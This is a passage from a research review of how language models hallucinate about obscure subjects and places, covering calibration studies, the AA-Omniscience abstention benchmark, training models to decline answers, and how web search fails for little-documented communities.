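They tested LLaMA-3-8B and a Mistral model on 12,293 facts from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer, then measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since some correct answers must also fall below that average.

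The researchers also grouped the subjects by monthly Wikipedia page views. The table shows all of LLaMA's answers for the least and most popular groups.

| LLaMA-3-8B's answers | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |

These figures are shares of all answers. Among errors alone, unassociated hallucinations made up 99% for the least popular subjects and 71% for the most popular. Associated errors therefore made up a far larger share of the errors about popular subjects than of those about obscure ones.

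Unassociated errors are much easier to detect than associated ones. The next table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers in LLaMA.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on the last token before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |

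When LLaMA correctly says where Obama was born, a lot of information flows from his name to the answer, and the model concentrates its probability on a few cities linked to him. The same happens when it wrongly says he was born in Chicago, so a probe has little to distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. For Brenda Johnston, little information flows from the name, and the probability spreads over many plausible cities. Both the weak flow and the low probability show that the model is guessing.

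These scores probably overstate how useful the signals would be for questions only about obscure subjects. Most of the correct answers in the comparison concern better-known subjects, and page views alone reach 0.87 without any information about the answer. A detector could therefore score well mostly by separating famous subjects from obscure ones. One that rejected every answer about the least popular subjects would be right 95% of the time, but it would reject every correct answer about them. Cheang and colleagues do not report how well the signals work within that group.

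Models can also be highly confident on obscure subjects. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which small models had given a probability of at least 95%. On PopQA, the right answer was outside the model's 100 most probable options in about 35% of these cases for Mistral-7B and 19% for Qwen-8B. On TriviaQA, whose subjects are better known, this happened in fewer than 8.3% of cases. Searching the model's next most probable options for the correct answer would therefore often fail on obscure subjects.

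Cheang and colleagues also trained LLaMA to decline questions. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that had led to such errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had led to them to only 33%. Training a model to decline can therefore prevent many invented answers about obscure subjects, but the model also gives considerably fewer correct answers.

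### Newer models

Most of these studies used small or older models. Some newer models are fairly well calibrated overall. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an average calibration error of about 7 percentage points for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 or more. In one set of 123 such answers, its average confidence was 98.5% and its accuracy was 82.9%. All these figures are averages over many questions, so the gap between confidence and accuracy could be much larger on obscure subjects, as in the example of cities and villages.

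Models' confidence tends to fall too little on hard questions in general. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to guess how long a person would live and how likely the guess was to be off by no more than a given number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it could be off by up to 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%.

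Reasoning models adjusted their confidence much better than the others. Their confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. But the question gave the margin of error, which made the difficulty obvious. A question about a village festival may look as easy as one about a famous festival, so the same models might not adjust their confidence as well.

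*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) reports the closest test of how calibration varies with popularity in recent models. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommended films, toys or local businesses based on a user's earlier choices, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Ravikumar had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check whether each recommendation, including its own, was in the relevant catalogue.

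| Catalogue | Recommendations found in it |
|---|---|
| Films (MovieLens) | 97–99% |
| Local businesses (Yelp) | 61–88% |
| Toys (Amazon) | 39–51% |

The models' average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 across all three catalogues, so they were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys. Three models were underconfident about local businesses, and one, GPT-OSS 120B, was overconfident.

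Ravikumar also compared users who next chose a popular item with those who next chose an obscure one. For toys, the share of recommendations found in the catalogue fell from 52% to 28% for Mistral Large and from 50% to 40% for Claude, while both models' confidence barely changed. For local businesses, the calibration error rose slightly for three models and fell slightly for Llama 3.3 70B. The users were grouped by the popularity of what they chose next, not of what the model recommended, so the comparison is only a rough test of how models treat obscure items. A recommended toy missing from the catalogue could also be real.

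Ravikumar suspects that the models were rating how good a recommendation was, not how likely the item was to be in the catalogue. Discarding the least confident recommendations reduced the share missing from the catalogue by at most 1.65 percentage points. A prompt that referred to the catalogue changed confidence inconsistently. For local businesses, Llama's confidence rose from 75 to 86 as its recommendations improved, but Claude's fell from 67 to 53 even though more of its recommendations were in the catalogue.

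### Calibration by place

No published study of models released in 2026 appears to compare stated confidence with accuracy separately for small and large places. *LocalBench* found a gap between confidence and accuracy on questions about American counties, but the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier. Ravikumar's study covers businesses from several cities but does not break down the results by city or neighbourhood.

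There is some evidence that models assign lower probabilities to text about unfamiliar places. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is high when a model gives text a low probability. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) tested models on questions about time in pairs of places. Llama 3 answered 53.9% correctly when both place names had fairly low perplexity and 29.9% when both had very high perplexity. *TailNLG* (2026) also found higher perplexity for subjects with few facts in Wikidata than for well-known ones such as London. Neither result shows that a model would tell a user it was less sure.

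Language can also affect confidence, which matters for places where residents do not use English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) asked the same general-knowledge questions in several languages. GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin. Because the questions were the same, this gap reflects the language, not how well documented the subjects were. A test of calibration by place would need to ask the same questions in one language about places of different sizes, with a reliable answer key for the smallest ones.

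## Scoring models for declining to answer (AA-Omniscience)

A model that can partly detect when it doesn't know something may still answer. In OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai and colleagues argued that most tests encourage this by giving a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a test asks when a village chapel opened, and a model gives 1887 a 10% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns none, so to maximize its score the model should guess however small its chance. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found only one that gave any credit for admitting ignorance. Companies that train and select models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess. The singleton bound explains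 why a base model makes things up, and the grading argument offers a reason why later training has not stopped it.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right:

expected score = p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set k/(1 + k) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

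k = t/(1 − t)

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the instructions for each test. A low threshold may suit a pub quiz, where a guess is welcome, but someone about to drive two hours to a hot spring would want a much higher one.

The rule also depends on how well calibrated the model is. In the earlier example, a model was 70% confident about villages but right only 20% of the time. With a one-point penalty, it would answer all 100 questions, because 70% is above the threshold, and would score 20 − 80 = −60. With a three-point penalty, it would decline all 100 and score zero, but withhold the 20 answers it would have gotten right.

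### How the test works

AA-Omniscience, which Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, uses a one-point penalty. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous. The researchers tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure the set was hard enough.

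Some of the questions cover facts as obscure as details about a village. One example question in the marking instructions is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The answer is Faulkner County, so a reply of "Polk County" is wrong.

Models take the test without search. The prompt tells them to be clear if they do not know the answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Another model then marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or declined, and two main measures follow:

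net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (partly right + wrong + declined)

The one-point penalty makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, but the prompt does not mention the penalty. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure is following the instructions, but it will miss out on points by withholding answers it thinks are 70% likely to be right.

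A model that declined every question would have a net score of zero, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models tested in November 2025, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. But even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. The researchers suggest that a later version of the benchmark could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to 33%.

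### Scores since November 2025

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score at launch, 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly, so it must have answered about 31% incorrectly. Grok 4 answered more questions correctly, 39%, but it answered about as many incorrectly, so its net score was barely above zero. GPT-5.1 was the only other model with a positive score, according to the launch article by Jackson and colleagues.

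Scores on the same 6,000 questions then rose quickly. In an early 2026 table from Jackson and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 33, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 26 and GPT-5.5 scores 20. In their later table, GPT-6 Astra scores 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 43. Models improved both by answering more questions correctly and by declining more often, and two releases from September 2026 combined these changes differently.

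Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Multiplying each rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives about 22.0 wrong answers per 100 questions for Fable 5 and 23.8 for Fable 5.1. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so its net score did not change. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would have scored 3.6 points lower than Fable 5.

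GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Combined with Astra's net score of 44, these figures imply the following split.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 3% |
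| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% |

Astra gave about half as many wrong answers as Sol, but it might have given more right answers if it had guessed as often as Sol did.

Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. It removed the 600 questions it had published and questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. The new version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but most models score lower on v1.1, so the revision cannot explain why the best scores are now so much higher than 4.8.

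### The leaders in November 2026

On November 1, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on the revised test, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Google has since released another model, Gemini 4 Neon.

Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. If it answered c questions out of 100 correctly, it answered 0.11 × (100 − c) incorrectly, and the difference between the two is its net score:

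c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54

1.11c = 65, so c = 58.6

That leaves 41.4 questions it did not get right. It got 11% of these (4.6) wrong, and declined to answer the other 36.9 or got them partly right.

Artificial Analysis lists an accuracy of 68% for Fable 5.1. Its net score is 46, so it gave 68 − 46 = 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Dividing 22 by the 32 questions it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 69%.

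| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Excluding partly right answers, about one in 14 of Carbon's answers was wrong, compared with about one in four of Fable's. Fable gave roughly nine more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Carbon. Fable is the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

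The difference would probably matter more for an obscure subject, because the model is likely to answer fewer questions correctly. If each model correctly answered 20 of 100 questions about a village, and hallucinated on the other 80 at the same rate as on this test, Carbon would give 9 wrong answers and Fable 55. About 70% of the answers Carbon gave would be right, compared with 27% of Fable's. Carbon would reply "I don't know" to most of the questions, which is less helpful than an answer, but the user would at least know to look elsewhere.

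A low hallucination rate alone does not make a model useful. Jackson and colleagues' later table on the original questions lists a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model that can store few facts. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the revised test, 4%, but its net score was no higher than Fable's 46. These figures imply that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

A declined question is also not always free of falsehoods, as Jung and Gonen found when they read models' refusals about invented names.

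### Credit for declining in a general ranking

Kalai and colleagues wanted the tests behind general model rankings to stop rewarding guesses. They thought separate hallucination tests would not be enough, because companies pay more attention to the general rankings. Artificial Analysis has partly made that change in its Intelligence Index, which ranks models on several tests combined. In the version announced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), AA-Omniscience accounts for 15% of the total, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating.

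This appears to affect the rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's tie with GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations. But the other knowledge test in the current index, HLE-Diamond, counts for 10% and awards no points for declining to answer.

Combining the two AA-Omniscience measures also creates an odd incentive, because a model can lose points by answering one more question correctly. With 68 right answers, 22 wrong and 10 declined or partly right, Fable 5.1 gets 6.80 index points for accuracy and 1.56 for not hallucinating, 8.36 in total. If it answered one of the declined questions correctly and nothing else changed, its accuracy points would rise to 6.90. But its hallucination rate would also rise, from 22 in 32 to 22 in 31, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly.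 Its total would fall slightly, to 8.35. The net score does not have this flaw, since it always rises with another right answer.

### Training and prompting models to decline

The simplest training method is to ask a model questions with known answers, replace its wrong replies with "I don't know", and train it on the result. The model learns to decline similar questions, but it also declines some it could have answered.

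Suppose training makes a model decline 82% of the questions it would have got wrong and 29.5% of those it would have got right, the rates Cheang and colleagues reported for LLaMA-3-8B and one kind of error. A model that had been getting 50 of 100 questions right would lose 15 right answers and avoid 41 wrong ones, raising its net score from 0 to 26. A model that had been getting 90 right would lose about 27 right answers and avoid about 8 wrong ones, lowering its net score from 80 to about 62. Such training therefore helps most on subjects that a model knows poorly.

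Reinforcement learning offers more control over this trade-off. The model produces many replies, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else, including declining, earns 0, training has the same fault as the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised. *TruthRL* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one, the same values as AA-Omniscience's net score. Across four sets of factual questions, this reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and raised a truthfulness score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, by 21.1%. If both changes are in percentage points, the extra caution also lowered the share of right answers by about 8 points.

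*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) leaves the decision to decline until later. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and training uses this reward, where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 loses 0.81 points, while the same answer at 0.1 loses only 0.01. The model scores best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues reported much better calibration with no loss of accuracy. A user or program can then choose a confidence threshold to suit the question, and loses right answers only when their confidence falls below it.

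Prompting takes fewer resources than training, since it only requires adding an instruction such as the one in AA-Omniscience. Its effect varies widely by model. With the same prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol declined or partly answered about 3% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra about 18%. Such instructions barely affect some models, such as Llama 3 8B in the tests with invented bacteria.

Models should lose few right answers by declining questions about arbitrary facts they don't know, such as a person's birthday, because a guess would almost never be right. OpenAI's SimpleQA results fit this, since gpt-5-thinking-mini declined far more often than o4-mini but gave almost as many right answers, although other differences between the two models may also have contributed. Models would lose more right answers by declining questions that allow good guesses, such as which country a village with a French name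 is in.

### Reasoning training can weaken abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which could not be properly answered because the answer is unknown, the question left out something essential, or it assumed something false. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields that such training concentrates on. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. A carefully written prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

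The reward is a likely cause, because reasoning training typically uses problems that have an answer, so models are never rewarded for declining. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song and colleagues, 2025) found that standard training of this kind could cut refusals of unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the models' ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

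*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that reasoning lets models recall many obscure facts that they have stored but cannot produce directly. But it may also make them more likely to answer when they have not stored the fact. This is avoidable, since GPT-6 Astra reasons before answering and still declined far more often than its predecessor.

*AbstentionBench* provides only indirect evidence about how models handle questions on small places. A missing detail or false assumption in a question gives a careful reader a reason to decline, but "When did the village hall open?" is a valid question that the model may be unable to answer.

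### From professional questions to villages

AA-Omniscience does not sort its questions by place or by how well known their subjects are, so its scores do not show whether a model declines more often as documents become scarcer. Applying the scores to small communities, as the imagined village example above does, is therefore an inference. The test also takes its facts from publications that a model could have learned from, whereas many facts about a village were never published.

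Results from other tests suggest that a model that often declines to answer one set of questions will not reliably do so on another. Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions in *KGHaluBench* but none of the non-numerical ones in *LocalBench*. GPT-4o declined most of *LocalBench*'s numerical questions and almost none of the others, although both kinds concerned counties. Differences in the prompts may explain some of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4's results, but GPT-4o's results differed within a single test.

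Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate is a reason to expect it to invent less about villages than Claude Fable 5.1 does, but the difference could be much larger or smaller than on professional questions. A model might decline to name the county in an old Arkansas court case because the question is plainly difficult, but confidently give opening hours for a village café because it has learned typical café hours.

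## Web search when local sources are few

Most chatbots can now search the web, so a model that never learned when the pub in Weldborough stops serving food may still be able to look it up. But a search adds several steps between the question and the answer, and each can fail when people have written little about the place.

1. The model writes a search query. If it leaves out the pub or the village, the results will be about something else.
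2. A search engine looks for matching pages. Perhaps no page gives the kitchen's hours, or the closest match is a pub with a similar name elsewhere.
3. The model chooses among the results. If there are only two or three, it may rely on an old listing or on a false page, such as the article that advertised the village's hot springs.
4. It reads the pages, which may be in a language it handles badly.
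5. It answers. If the pages don't give the hours, it can say so, or it can fill in hours that are typical of a country pub.

### Which stage fails most often

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, sorted search errors by stage. The paper's current version describes August 2026 tests of four models on two sets of questions. One set has 783 questions about fixed facts that the models could have learned in training. The other has 288 questions about facts that had changed since training, such as who now runs a company.

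With search, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on the fixed facts rose from 41.4% to 74.7%. It searched on 681 of the 783 questions. Search corrected 295 wrong answers, made 33 right answers wrong and left 143 wrong. On the changed facts, which it could not answer correctly without searching, it scored 60.8%.

Two people then read a sample of the failed searches and assigned each failure to a stage.

| Cause of Claude Haiku 4.5's error | Fixed facts | Changed facts |
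|---|---|---|
| Poor search query | 58% | 39% |
| Outdated, weak or insufficient sources | 28% | 48% |
| Good source, wrongly used | 15% | 13% |

The other three models also seldom made mistakes once they had a good page. Haiku's figures are the safest to use, because some of the larger models' figures contradict each other. For example, Kale gives GPT-5's accuracy on fixed facts without search as 75.5%, but based on the counts of its individual answers, it can be at most 47%. Kale also reports that search made all four models overconfident. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time with search, so overconfidence could account for a calibration error of at most 9.3 percentage points, but the reported error is 17.

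Kale chose questions that a standard search would answer in its first one or two results. A simple program that gave Haiku the titles and summaries of Google's top two results raised its score on the changed facts to 85.3%. A village pub may have no page that answers the question, so poor sources would probably cause a larger share of the errors there.

### Finding a page about a rare name

A search program may miss a page that exists. BM25, the word-matching program used in the PopQA study, gives more weight to words that few pages contain. Learned retrievers, such as Contriever, which the same study used, turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. They can match "Where did she grow up?" with a passage about someone's childhood, even if the two share no words.

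Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, showed that a retriever with this ability can do worse on simple questions about entities. They built EntityQuestions from 24 types of fact in Wikidata, with questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", and counted how often one of the first 20 passages retrieved contained the answer. DPR, a learned retriever, succeeded on 49.7% of the questions and BM25 on 72.0%. On Natural Questions, which DPR was trained on, DPR had beaten BM25 by 80.1% to 64.4%.

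The difference was greatest for facts about people. On birthplaces, DPR scored 25.4% and BM25 75.3%. DPR did well for the most common names, but its accuracy fell quickly as names became rarer. BM25's accuracy depended less on how common the name was. BM25 matches words, and most pages that contain an unusual name will be about the right person.

DPR could handle rare names after suitable training. Further training on birthplace questions raised its score to 73.9%, even though the training names shared no words with those in the test. Nearly all the improvement came from changing how it represented passages. Before this training, its representations of passages about birthplaces were so similar that it could barely distinguish them. But the training also lowered its score on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

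Later work has closed this gap. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) trained a retriever to imitate word matching and combined it with DPR. Together they scored 73.6% on EntityQuestions, compared with 70.8% for BM25 (this paper averages the results differently). *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (2024) uses the names in a question to retrieve documents about those entities directly.

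*With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) found that newer learned retrievers still miss some subjects. The study used the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, such as the one on Romanesque architecture, as the query. It then checked whether a retriever ranked a linked subject, such as a particular St Martin's Church, in the top 50 of 800 candidates. Contriever did so about 11% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, and some newer retrievers did much better. The test is harder than ordinary use, because someone who wants to know when a church opened would type its name.

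One remedy predicts which subjects a retriever will miss and adds background text about them to the index. This improved the ranking of results for all eight retrievers tested. But the added text comes from Wikipedia, so it can't help with a chapel that has no article there.

Word matching still has trouble with shared names such as Buffalo. Sciavolino and colleagues cite AmbER, an earlier set of tests on telling apart subjects that share a name, in which models did much worse on the rarer subjects. Chatbots often rely on commercial search engines, whose methods are private, so these results don't show how often a chatbot misses a village's page.

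### Whose news a chatbot uses in Latin America

The choice of pages also matters, and *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on it. Their November 2026 audit compares the news sources that chatbots and search engines use for the same questions. It does not check whether the answers were correct, so it gives no hallucination rate.

The researchers chose 1,901 news events from late April and May 2025 in Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile, Peru, Venezuela, El Salvador and Haiti. They selected from the most and least reported events in a global news database, excluding any with fewer than five mentions. GPT-4o mini turned each event into a question, such as where exactly a truck robbery on the Mexico–Puebla highway took place.

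They put the questions to three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo), keeping the first ten results, and to four models with web search (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar). They asked each question in English and in Spanish, Portuguese or French, with the user's location set to the country concerned or to the United States. They made 49,207 requests in all.

When people searched from their own country in the local language, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The share was 3.6 percentage points lower for GPT-4o mini, 9.2 lower for Claude, 9.5 lower for Grok and 11.6 lower for Perplexity. Results for other users were mixed. For example, when someone in the country asked in English, GPT-4o mini used more domestic news than the search engines did.

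The second measure, the "effective number" of outlets, shows how widely a system spreads its choices. It equals 1/C, where C is the chance that two of the system's replies, chosen at random, give the same outlet when one outlet is picked from each. A system that drew evenly on 100 outlets would score 100, and one that relied mostly on a few would score far less. The table gives the results for questions about the same country.

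| System | Local user, local language | User in the United States, English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16 | 12 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29 | 33 |
| Grok 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Google | 24 | 80 |
| Yahoo | 45 | 83 |
| Bing | 54 | 87 |

According to the abstract, language models return less diverse sources than search engines. That holds for English questions, but for local users Claude and Grok both drew on more outlets than Google, the most widely used search engine. The comparison with GPT-4o mini is also uneven, because the researchers could see only the sources it cited but counted all ten results from the search engines. If the best-known outlets tend to come first, a shorter list will look more concentrated.

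A low domestic share can be reasonable, since 771 of the 1,901 events involved more than one country. A question about an American court's ruling on Venezuelan migrants, for example, may be best answered from American news. A few events don't belong under the country they are listed for. One of the printed examples for Mexico asks about a Kentucky Derby party in the Quad Cities, in the American Midwest.

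Domestic outlets made up more than half of the news sources, on average, only in Brazil and Argentina. Their share generally rose with the number of websites registered under a country's own domain, so both kinds of search tended to rely more on foreign sites where there were fewer local ones.

The audit is less informative about small places within a country, because it counts a São Paulo newspaper as domestic for an event in an Amazonian village a thousand miles away. The researchers also don't report results separately for the most and least covered events, which might have shown whether sourcing gets worse when there is less coverage. The questions about Haiti were in French, although far more Haitians speak Haitian Creole. The four models are small or old, so newer ones may select sources differently.

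Using sources in several languages can cause errors. Kerche and colleagues cite an experiment in which models answered 61.6% of questions about recent news correctly when the documents were translated into English, and 57.6% when they were not.

### Checking claims from six regions

An earlier study did measure accuracy. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) asked three models to label 600 statements as true, false or unclear. Half the statements were true, and equal numbers came from each of six regions. The researchers call Africa, Latin America and the Middle East the Global South, and Asia-Pacific, Europe and North America the Global North.

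Each model judged every statement in three conditions. First it received only the statement. Then it worked as an agent that could look up Wikipedia pages before answering. Finally it received the article the statement came from, which for false statements was a fact-check by the news agency AFP. The table shows accuracy for the North minus accuracy for the South, in percentage points.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
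|---|---|---|---|
| Statement alone | 19 | 14 | 14 |
| Wikipedia agent | 19 | 29 | 16 |
| Source article supplied | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When given the right article, all three models were about 99% accurate, and the gap almost disappeared. This fits Kale's finding that models usually use a good page well. It is an easy version of the task, though, because a fact-check already contains the verdict.

Coelho and colleagues conclude that access to Wikipedia widened the gap. The gap grew clearly for Claude, slightly for Llama and not at all for GPT-4o. They also count "unclear" answers as errors, and so describe GPT-4o and Claude as worse than random guessing with Wikipedia. The results look different when "unclear" answers are separated from wrong ones.

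| Model | Condition | Right | Wrong | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Statement alone | 65% | 4% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | Wikipedia agent | 33% | 1% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Statement alone | 85% | 7% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wikipedia agent | 49% | 4% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Statement alone | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wikipedia agent | 80% | 16% | 4% |

All three models gave fewer wrong verdicts with Wikipedia than without it, and GPT-4o gave only seven in 600. But GPT-4o and Claude declined to answer more often, probably because an encyclopedia rarely mentions the rumours that AFP checks. As a result, questions about Africa or the Middle East more often went unanswered. The study doesn't divide the wrong verdicts by region, so it can't show whether the risk of a wrong verdict also remained higher there.

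In one of the paper's examples, a model answers without clear support. Given a claim about Vladimir Putin insulting "rich Africans", GPT-4o's agent requested two nonexistent sections of Putin's Wikipedia page, then read one on his public image and correctly answered "false". The excerpt of that section printed in the paper is unrelated to Africa, so GPT-4o may have relied on its training data or guessed.

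### When the few available pages are bad

When a community has very few sources, outsiders may fill the gap, as they have in Wikipedia's smaller language editions. MIT Technology Review reported in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) that Kenneth Wehr began by deleting almost everything in the Greenlandic edition when he took it over about four years earlier.

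In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a member of the committee responsible for Wikipedia's language editions has since accepted a proposal to close the edition. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation had "frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language".

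MIT Technology Review audited the Wikipedia edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. Wikipedia is sometimes the largest online source of text in a small language, so AI companies train translation systems on these pages. People then use those systems to produce more bad pages.

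This evidence concerns the quality of the language, and a badly translated article may still give the right founding date. Neither source measures how often chatbots repeat errors from such pages, but a model that searches in Greenlandic has little else to compare these pages with. Better information may exist in Danish. Eurac Research's *Greenland* notes that public authorities there often issue legal documents in Danish, and a model would have to search in that language to find them.

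Models can use content from an unreliable source even after being warned about it. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised two documents, one reliable and one not, with instructions to ignore the unreliable one. None of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept the unreliable document's content entirely out of their summaries. Those models had a reliable document to use, but a model searching for Weldborough's hot springs while the article about them was online might have found no page that said they didn't exist.

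### Where search helps most

Search helps most when a model would otherwise answer badly and a good page exists. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new model, a smaller model with search clearly beat a larger one without it on short factual questions. But averages on such questions are a poor guide to less documented regions. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that only 8.4% of SimpleQA questions refer to the Global South, and that about a third of those are about Colombia and draw on its colonial administrative records.

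Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, took 500 names from real chat logs, so their subjects were closer to what people ask about. They asked seven models to describe each one with and without search, and had another model score the descriptions. Without search, the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored poorly or moderately on 350 of the names, and search improved 44% of those descriptions. It scored highly on the other 150, and search made 32% of those worse. Some of this contrast would appear even if search did nothing, because scores that are unusually high or low by luck tend to be closer to the average on a second attempt.

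For GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, search made almost no difference on average. It scored 0.85 out of 1 without search, 0.86 when it had to search every time and 0.85 when it could choose whether to search. Taking the better of the answers with and without search for each name would have given 0.94, though luck inflates that figure too. Search therefore helped on many subjects and hurt on many others, much as it did for GPT-3 on PopQA, but these effects largely cancelled out in the average. Search had similarly uneven effects in the tests on American counties and city restaurants.

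Adaptive Retrieval, the method from the PopQA study, used a subject's page views to decide when to search. Wu and colleagues instead trained small programs on the internal activity of the six open models. These programs were better than a model's own judgment at predicting whether it needed help, but they were much less reliable at predicting whether a search would provide that help, because that depends on what the search engine returns. The programs may therefore detect that a model lacks information about a village pub, but the model has to search to find out whether the pub's opening hours are online.
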